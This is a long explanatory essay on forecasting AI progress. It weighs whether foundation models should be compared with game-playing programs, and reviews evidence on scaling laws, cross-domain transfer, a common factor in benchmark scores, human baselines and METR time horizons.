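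New abilities can also arrive without a dedicated project, though chess programs never acquired a second skill this way. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the larger model could take on a new task from only a description in its prompt, an ability that nobody had specifically trained for or anticipated.

The third reason to change class is that the performance of language models follows scaling laws, formulas that relate it to the computing power used in training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested two such formulas for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries problems and receives rewards for correct answers. With C for computing power and R for the score, they are

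R = R₀ + B log(C/C₀)

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C₁/C)ᴮ)

The first formula rises without limit, while the second levels off at A. The researchers fitted both to the first 200 steps of training and then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing power used. The formulas predicted later scores well in mathematics, the main subject of the training, but less reliably in coding and planning.

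The two curves were often almost identical over the first 200 steps. Afterwards, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the first curve, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. A forecaster who extrapolates from computing power therefore can't always tell whether progress is about to slow. Doubling computing power is also a small step compared with the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

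### The case for the old class

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that foundation models are not technically new, since neural networks and training without labels had existed for decades. A more serious objection is that developers still choose which domains to improve. After pretraining, they collect problems and ways of grading answers for the work they care about, especially mathematics and code. Domains they neglect can lag far behind. For example, leading general-purpose models play chess much worse than Queen, the language model trained specifically for it. On this view, a foundation model is many narrow projects that share one set of weights, and a forecaster should still ask when developers will work on each domain.

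The strength of this objection depends on how much training in one domain improves ability in others. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested this by applying RL in one domain and measuring performance in others.

Models seem to improve at mathematics with almost any training. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model improved at mathematics whether it was trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training a model on games improved its algebra by 21.8%, even though it stayed poor at the games.

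Training in other domains does less to improve logic and puzzle-solving. The model in *When Domains Interact* hardly improved at either without training on that kind of problem. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) similarly found that training in other domains improved performance in mathematics, code and science, but did little for logic, simulation and questions about tables. The paper attributes this to pretraining, which covers the first three subjects much more thoroughly, so further training of almost any kind brings out knowledge the model already has. Even in those three subjects, the gains were much smaller on the harder tests.

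Other results conflict on whether training on mathematics helps with coding and puzzles. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that it raised puzzle scores from 9% to as much as 24% but made coding worse. The model that Huan and colleagues trained on mathematics with rewards improved at coding, from 29.7% to 40.6%. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics barely affected coding or science, and larger models got worse at a logic puzzle.

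Cheng and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better while the other got worse. Transfer therefore depends on the original model as well as the training problems, so an experiment with one model is a poor guide to others.

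They suggest that RL mainly changes how often a model uses each problem-solving strategy. In their simplified theory, training keeps the strategies that work best on similar practice problems, drops the rest, and doesn't change how often the model uses the remaining strategies relative to each other. Suppose a model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and training keeps A and B. The model will then use A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. Its success rate rises from 30% to 37.5% on a task that only B can solve, and falls from 20% to zero on a task that only C can solve.

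The Qwen model's answers fit this fairly well. On 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question, though the original might have found it with more attempts. Training usually raised the share of problems that a model solved at the first attempt but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task the original Qwen model could rarely do, the first share rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and the second from 34% to 51%.

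These experiments favour the old class for RL, because gains outside the target domain are unreliable. But they leave pretraining unchanged, so they provide little evidence about its effects, and pretraining is the main reason to think that many domains improve together. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* also found that training on a mixture of domains worked at least as well as training on one alone, whereas Gato had become worse at Atari games when it learned other tasks. To add a domain, a developer now needs suitable problems and a way to grade the answers, which is far less than the designers of chess programs had to supply. Most plausibly, basic competence arrives in many domains together, while expert skill still depends on which domains developers target. How long the general crossing takes would then depend largely on how many domains they can target at once.

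### The imitation hypothesis

Language models may also progress at their own pace because they start by imitating people. In a 2025 online discussion that followed Yudkowsky's concession about the distance from the village idiot to Einstein, one participant used this to explain why progress had not been faster. Pretraining takes a model from random weights to something like human level within months, because the internet contains an enormous amount of ordinary people's writing. Examples of outstanding thinking are much harder to collect, so researchers have to find other ways to improve the model beyond ordinary human level, and each one takes work.

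If this is right, the human range looks wide for language models because they learn by imitating people. Forecasters should then expect language models to reach human level fast and improve slowly afterwards, a pattern they would not predict from the game programs or by extrapolating steady progress. An AI that did not depend on imitation might still go from ordinary to outstanding ability very quickly, as Yudkowsky suggested with his drawing.

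Another participant replied that measured progress shows no such slowdown. Time horizons kept growing smoothly, and if anything faster, after GPT-4, when developers no longer relied mainly on larger pretraining runs. The first participant answered that the relevant comparison was with a single training run, in which a model climbs from nothing to roughly human level without any new ideas from researchers. A third participant pointed out that the two agreed about the growth rate but were looking at different spans of time.

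Crossing times measure calendar time across successive models, so the reply is more relevant here. Later progress in mathematics supports only part of the hypothesis. Developers did need something besides human text, namely rewards for answers a computer could check, but scores on FrontierMath's hardest problems rose very quickly. The hypothesis may still hold for work that is hard to check, where developers have fewer alternatives to imitation.

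### How forecasts changed after 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If its release led forecasters to change reference class, their predicted dates for general AI should have become much earlier, and at first they did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

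Newer surveys don't show forecasts continuing to move earlier. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. The median date among superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, was 2047. The 2023 survey gave a slightly earlier date, even though it set a higher bar of machines that outperform people at every task. The two surveys had different respondents, so the later date doesn't show that experts have become more cautious.

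The panel's forecasts of time horizons are more revealing. When the survey opened, the best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success, and the median expert expected the best horizon to reach eight hours by 2030. That implies a doubling every year and a half to two years, compared with Kokotajlo's four months. The same experts expected a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. They apparently expected progress to become much slower than it had recently been. Someone who still gave the older record a lot of weight would make such a forecast, but so might someone who doubted that developers could keep adding computing power.

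In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes making this kind of compromise. Todd, a panel member, was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or return to the earlier average. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the two and proved too slow. Experts and superforecasters in general also underestimated progress over the following 18 months, while leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic.

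The largest forecasting miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Within two years, Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. This doesn't settle which reference class is right, because mathematics is one of the domains that developers targeted most heavily, so a sudden advance there fits the old class as well as the new one. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now.

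Forecasters who disagree about long-run AI progress may agree about the next year. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its survey on 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence, and that their benchmark forecasts were about right. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, those who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The two groups differed over how much one can infer about general capability from benchmark scores.

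The wording of a question may influence which reference class people use. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a median date of 2116 for when machines could fully automate every occupation, 69 years later than the date for machines that outperform people at every task. Yet a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The mention of occupations may have led people to imagine AI automating them one by one, as it had mastered games.

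### Tests that would separate the two classes

If foundation models belong to a new class, each generation should improve in domains that no developer has targeted at roughly the same pace as elsewhere. If they resemble game programs, performance in those domains should lag until a developer works on them, then improve quickly. Researchers could test this by choosing a range of obscure tasks now, keeping them private, and trying each new model on them. Popular benchmarks wouldn't work, because developers may train for them.

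A large developer could run a more direct experiment by training two copies of a leading model and leaving one domain's problems out of the reinforcement learning for one of them. If that copy were only a few months behind the other in the domain, most of its ability there would have come from general training. A gap of several years would support using the old reference class. To test pretraining as well, the developer would have to pretrain a model without the domain's text, which would be much more expensive and could damage related skills.

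An easier test would use scaling laws. Researchers could estimate how performance rises with computing power in some domains, then use those estimates to predict the scores of later models in others. So far, the runs by Cheng and colleagues favour keeping the history of game programs as the reference class, because predictions were less reliable outside mathematics. However, the runs covered only a doubling of computing power. Successful predictions over several generations of models, including in domains that developers had ignored, would be a good reason to abandon that reference class.

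## Whether AI abilities rise together

AI improved rapidly at mathematics in 2026. Whether this suggests that it will soon improve as fast at law, medicine and management depends partly on whether a common factor underlies performance in all four domains. If one does, progress in any of them is evidence about the others.

Psychologists have long asked the same question about people. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed this to a single general intelligence, g. Later researchers found the same pattern across many populations and kinds of test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

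Psychologists still disagree about what causes the pattern. A single capacity of the brain would produce it, but so would many small abilities that tests draw on in overlapping combinations, or separate abilities that strengthen each other as a child grows up. Krakauer therefore distinguishes the statistical pattern from the claim that one thing in the mind causes it, a distinction that also matters for AI.

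### Finding a common factor

Researchers usually look for a common factor with principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. It then finds a second weighted sum, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. Here is a made-up example with three models and three tests:

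| Model | Maths | Coding | Vision | Average | Maths minus vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | −20 |
| C | 75 | 70 | 65 | 70 | 10 |

The mean score on each test is 50, and the squared distances of the nine scores from 50 add up to 2,700. Here the first component is each model's average. Replacing every score with its model's average accounts for 2,400 of the 2,700, or 89%. The second component is the gap between maths and vision, which accounts for the remaining 11%.

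All three tests have positive weights in the first component, so a model that scores highly on it tends to do well on all three. In the second component, maths and vision have opposite signs, so it describes what a model specialises in.

### How closely benchmark scores agree

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models (its description of the method gives 15), using only benchmarks that had at least five models in common with each of the others. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. When Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, so a model's rank on one benchmark is almost as good a guide to its rank on a benchmark in a different category as on one in the same category.

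In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half of the variation in scores, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored highly on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

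Other collections of scores have an even stronger first component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that it accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports 74% on 54 agentic benchmarks, though for only eight models, all using the same harness. When the harness varied too, the first component's share fell to 67%, and the second component mostly reflected which harness a model had used.

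Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested whether such patterns can predict unmeasured scores. They collected results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with more than three quarters of the possible scores missing, and found that two numbers per model were enough to predict most of the rest. They also predicted the scores of 27 models, using five results from each and the records of older models, with a median error of 4.8 percentage points. This is better evidence for a forecaster than a correlation within old data, although some errors could be much larger than the median.

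Their first component resembles Epoch AI's, but their second separates coding and long-document tasks from competition mathematics and agentic web search, whereas Epoch AI's second separates mathematics from agentic tasks. Researchers keep finding the same general component, but the later components depend on which models and tests they choose.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the common factor to put models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

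score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit better scores 73%, and a model two units better scores 88%.

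A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models connect those benchmarks. For the published index, Epoch AI requires at least four results per model and rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

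The method assumes a common factor, so the index's existence is not evidence that there is one. How closely the index reproduces the scores is better evidence, and on benchmarks with more than 25 results it accounted for an average of 71% of the variation. It was less accurate where companies specialise. Claude models scored higher than it predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on the image benchmark.

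Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering use the same scale as its general index, so GPT-6 Astra's 170 in mathematics is the performance expected of a model with a general index of 170. That is six points above its software engineering index. GPT-5 came out about a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 20 points higher. If points mean the same throughout the scale, GPT-6 Astra's lead in its stronger subject equals about four months of progress.

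### Whether the common factor is weakening

Krakauer asked whether the common factor has changed over time. The study covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but fewer than half of the possible scores were available. All 28 correlations among the eight benchmarks with enough data were positive. Nineteen models had results on all five of the main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation in these models' scores.

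Krakauer then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis without the science benchmark:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, the common factor was strongest while every company took the same approach, training bigger models on more data. It weakened as companies began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length, use tools or write code.

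There are too few models to establish this. Krakauer shuffled the scores within each benchmark to see how large a first component chance could produce. With seven models and four benchmarks, about one shuffle in twenty gave a first component of 64% or more. Chance has even more influence with four models, so the last figure in the table is almost no evidence. The fall from 92% to 80% is based on 15 models, and some of it could also be due to models getting close to full marks, where the small remaining differences in scores are partly noise. The high shares in the two larger collections from 2026 don't suggest that the common factor has broken up since.

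Krakauer also argues that abilities trade off against each other once the common factor is removed. After removing the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But this method produces negative correlations even when abilities don't trade off. Once we subtract a model's average from its scores, the remainders must add up to zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. With five equally weighted and equally variable tests, the correlations between the remainders average about −0.25, almost exactly Krakauer's figure. When Krakauer removed only the effect of release date, all ten correlations stayed positive.

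### What the benchmarks measure

A strong correlation between two tests is weaker evidence that AI abilities rise together if both tests measure the same ability. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that a valid test should correlate with other tests of the same ability, and only with those.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with scores on knowledge benchmarks as with scores on other reasoning benchmarks. Either the two abilities go together in language models or the benchmarks don't distinguish them, and the correlations don't show which.

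Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and found that a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did. Tests with free-form answers marked by another AI model tended to agree with each other. A benchmark can also measure something quite different from its label. Accuracy on BBQ, which is supposed to detect social bias, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

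These problems can make abilities look more closely related than they are, but differences in preparation can make them look less related. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared models on two mathematics benchmarks that ranked them differently. After each model adapted to the style of each test, the rankings became much more alike, so some of the original disagreement came from how familiar the models were with the tests.

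### Models released years apart

A 2025 model will score higher than a 2019 one on almost any benchmark, and Epoch AI warns that this inflates its correlations. The made-up table shows how large this effect can be. Models A, B and C come in the same order on every test, so every rank correlation is 1. If they were released in 2022, 2024 and 2026, scores would rise by an average of 20 points from one release to the next. Subtracting this trend leaves 5, −10 and 5 in maths and −5, 10 and −5 in vision, which have a correlation of −1. The passage of time could therefore explain the whole common factor in the table.

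Chess and Go programs both improved steadily for decades, so their yearly ratings would correlate almost perfectly, but a better chess program was no help at Go.

In the real data, however, much of the common factor remains after removing the trend. In Krakauer's five-benchmark analysis, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. In the July 2026 snapshot analysed in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The snapshot covered 96 model versions on 12 benchmarks, but some were the same model at different reasoning settings, which would naturally have similar strengths.

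Models from the same month also differ in size, and a company's small model is usually worse at most things than its largest one. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor among open models largely reflects model size. This weakens the case for a single mental ability, but it helps forecasters because it suggests that making a model bigger improves many abilities at once. However, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 open models and found that gains from size on one benchmark can come with losses on another.

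Removing the trend can also remove real progress, since, as Zhu notes, later models have better data and training methods. The fact that abilities have risen together so far is relevant to whether they will continue to, but it doesn't by itself show whether one cause or many separate efforts produced the rise.

### Tests within reach

Researchers prefer to run tests that current models find hard but not impossible. A test on which every model scores zero, or every model gets full marks, can't correlate with anything, so it drops out of the analysis. Desai and colleagues also left out tasks that take several turns or need human markers. The common factor therefore describes the kinds of work that researchers can test easily and that AI is currently learning to do. It is weak evidence about other kinds of work, such as folding shirts or running a hospital ward.

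Epoch AI suggests finding out how far the common factor extends by testing models on unusual tasks they haven't been trained on. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks would be unusual for a model.

### Correlation and transfer

Even if AI abilities were correlated across all kinds of work, that would not show that training a model in one domain improves it in another. Cities with more hospitals also tend to have more cinemas, but building a cinema does not improve medical care.

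Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. The post takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding had not made its models at the time exceptional at advanced mathematics.

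Epoch AI sees stronger evidence for the contingent world in how much developers spend on training material for particular industries. They would have little reason to spend it in a purely deep world. The contingent world also better fits the experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics improved one model's other skills and damaged another's. Both worlds allow a fast general crossing, but in the contingent world it lasts only as long as developers can pay for progress in every domain.

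### No scale with equal steps

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) accepts that models can be roughly ordered from less to more capable, but objects to measuring the distances between them. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as one from 20 to 30, but nobody has shown that a rise from 130 to 140 on the ECI is the same increase in capability as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI says that in theory these two ECI increases should be equally impressive.

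The distances come from the S-shaped curve in the ECI's formula. Under this curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a given benchmark counts as much as a rise from 50% to 73%. This is an assumption, and Lewis points out that a differently shaped curve fits the data about equally well. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

Changes in the benchmarks can distort the scale too. The ECI began to rise faster in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Researchers were also introducing many new reasoning tests, which separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older tests. Lewis suggests the acceleration may come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models, but admits the evidence also fits a real acceleration.

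Time horizons have real units, but we still can't determine from them how large an advance in capability is. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people 293 minutes, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had the same chance on tasks that take 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this one update would be a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined. If each doubling of the time horizon counts as one step, the update was worth about 1.3 steps.

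This objection applies to forecasts but mostly not to crossing times, which depend only on dates. Suppose the best model gains 15 points a year and a forecaster wants to know when AI will be 30 points better than today. Extending the trend gives two years, but if each point beyond today's level takes twice as much work as before, the answer is four years.

### How much one domain reveals about another

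For language models on tests like the existing ones, the evidence for a common factor is strong. The factor remains after researchers control for release dates, and it helps predict the scores of new models. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.68 means that a model one standard deviation above average in mathematics will typically be about two thirds of a standard deviation above average in coding. Just under half of the variation in coding scores is shared with mathematics scores. A breakthrough in mathematics should therefore raise a forecaster's expectations for other text-based work, but by less than for mathematics.

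With a strong common factor, the ranking of models also depends less on how we weight the domains. In the made-up table, C comes first and A last whatever positive weights we use.

Domains whose scores are correlated can still reach human level at different times, because a correlation ignores how high the scores are. Suppose we add a shirt-folding test to the table, on which A, B and C succeed 1%, 2% and 3% of the time. Shirt folding would correlate perfectly with coding, where they score 30%, 50% and 70%. If people succeed at both tasks 60% of the time, AI has already overtaken them at coding but has barely started on shirt folding. Even if all the scores rise together, AI can start on different domains decades apart, and that gap makes a large difference to the general crossing time.

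## How fast general-purpose models have crossed the human range

Researchers can now directly measure how fast general-purpose language models crossed part of the human range, rather than inferring it from chess or Go. On technical tests, the best models went from the level of an average person to that of an expert in about two and a half years. Progress looks much less complete on tests of real work.

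### Human levels on a single scale

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, compares models only with each other, so a score of 150 doesn't show whether a model is as good as a chemist. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds people to the index's scale. The lab treated each group of people as another model, entered the group's scores from published studies, and estimated its level with the same method.

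| Group | Level | AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human (mostly paid crowd workers) | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist (educated, but in another field) | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert (PhD-level specialist) | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer (such as an elite contestant) | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The dates come from a straight line fitted to the three best models at each point in time. The line rises one unit about every 15 months, and top performers are two units above experts, so AI is forecast to match top performers in October 2027, 29 months after May 2025. The 95% interval runs from May 2027 to March 2028, but it excludes uncertainty about how good top performers are. If the forecast is right, AI will have taken just under five years to go from average to outstanding.

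The pace of improvement has roughly held so far. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, 16 points higher than GPT-5 about a year earlier. The gain in the year before GPT-5 was 20 points.

The human levels are much less reliable than the models'. Each group has only two to four scores. The top performers' level is based on the scores of a three-time Olympiad gold medallist, who got 90% on hard contest mathematics, and the best player of GeoBench, a test of guessing where photographs were taken. When the lab updated its data later in 2026, it moved the medallist down to the expert group and reassigned a general-knowledge score from the experts to the best high-school students. The skilled generalists' score in contest mathematics comes from one computer science student who, according to the updated table,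 doesn't especially like mathematics. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and found that such problems are common.

The lab left out eight of the 38 benchmarks because they are easy for people and were designed to be hard for AI. When it included them, the average human scored higher than the experts, because ordinary people had mostly taken the tests that people find easy and experts had mostly taken the hard ones. The human range that models crossed from 2022 to 2025 is therefore the range on technical and scientific questions. One reader objected that average humans still have jobs, and the lab agreed that matching experts on a benchmark doesn't mean a model can replace those experts.

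### Four skills instead of one

In August 2026, the lab tried to fix this by giving every model and every group of people four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, instead of one. The expected score on a benchmark is then

score = c + (1 − c) σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)

where c is the score from guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty, σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, and each λ is how much the benchmark depends on that skill. The lab named the skills after the benchmarks that depend most on each of them.

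| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Best models around September 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, FrontierMath | Above every human group | – |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists | Past a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles | Above average humans, below experts | Experts in spring 2027, top performers in mid-2028 |
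| Older question answering | Tests from before 2024 | Not tested | – |

On the science axis, every model since 2023 scores above all the human groups. This reflects the design of the tests more than ability in science. On one chemistry benchmark, specialists with PhDs scored 43% and the best model scored 81%, because the questions cover the whole subject and nobody remembers all of it.

Models began crossing the human range most recently in fluid intelligence. The average test-taker scores 60% on ARC-AGI-2, a level the best models passed in the first half of 2026. If the forecast for top performers is right, this crossing will take about two years. It may take even less time, because GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 since the lab made its forecast.

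A single scale therefore makes progress look like a steady five-year climb, even though AI passed experts in one skill years before it passed the average person in another. The formula also assumes that enough strength in one skill can make up for any weakness in another. The lab tried a version in which each benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge.

These results are fragile. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs gave a different result, in which AI will soon have overtaken every human group at agentic work but is still below the average person at puzzles.

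### Time horizons in different domains

METR's time horizon avoids the problem of grading people by expertise, because it measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled professional needs to do it. METR fits a curve to each model's results. If h is the model's horizon and t the time a task takes a person, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The chance of success is 50% when t equals h. With β at its typical value of 0.6, it falls to about 35% on tasks twice as long as the horizon and rises to 80% on tasks a fifth as long. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and models usually finish several times faster. A model does not have an even chance on every task of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of about that length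 it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, found a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. Nearly all their tasks involved software or research, so in July 2025 METR looked for the same pattern in other domains. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimates how long people take to do each task in nine existing benchmarks and calculates the horizons from published scores.

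Models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and these doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A fifty-fold gap is five to six doublings, so at four months each, computer use was about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

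Crossing times depend more on these growth rates than on the horizons themselves. Going from one-minute tasks to 40-hour tasks takes a little over 11 doublings. That is about four years at four months per doubling and six and a half at seven months, but nearly 19 years at the rate of self-driving. Crossing times in different domains could therefore differ as much as those of ImageNet and StarCraft, even in the same decade.

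The time-horizon measure doesn't work everywhere. Models did almost as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones, so METR could not give a meaningful horizon for video. In software, the price of a freelance job hardly predicted whether a model could do it. METR also notes that its benchmarks mostly leave out the skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

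An AI's time horizon in one domain can be a very poor guide to its abilities in others. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) cites a rough calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, who converted chess ratings into time horizons. By that measure, AI could already do tasks lasting hours or days in the early 1990s, and tasks lasting decades by 2025. The conversion is speculative, but few people would have accepted the same figures for programming or medicine.

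### Longer horizons in 2026

Horizons have since grown faster, by about tenfold a year compared with threefold before 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. Within weeks, METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

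By then METR was running out of hard tasks. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's assessment, which now includes much longer tasks, and reported that measuring such capabilities was becoming more difficult. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

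METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave its longer tasks to more skilled people, which outsiders can't check.

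Equal multiples of human time also aren't equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that nearly all tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for the systems. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in horizons was easy to achieve, which makes the continued growth at longer horizons more impressive.

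### Real work

Time horizons come from clearly specified tasks that a computer can mark. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, comes closer to ordinary office work. It contains assignments from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals compare the AI's work with another professional's without knowing which is which. At launch, they judged the best model's work at least as good in just under half of the comparisons. By December, OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2.

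The Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, at almost the same time as GDPval, but gave a very different result. It tests AI agents on complete freelance projects, such as animations and architectural plans, and counts a project as a success if a client would accept the work. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. GDPval tasks come with background files and require one piece of work, whereas a freelance project may need several kinds of software and many rounds of checking. A model can therefore match professionals at parts of a job and still fail at nearly all whole jobs.

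More recent tests still find a gap between models and people. Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, and models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas the best models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

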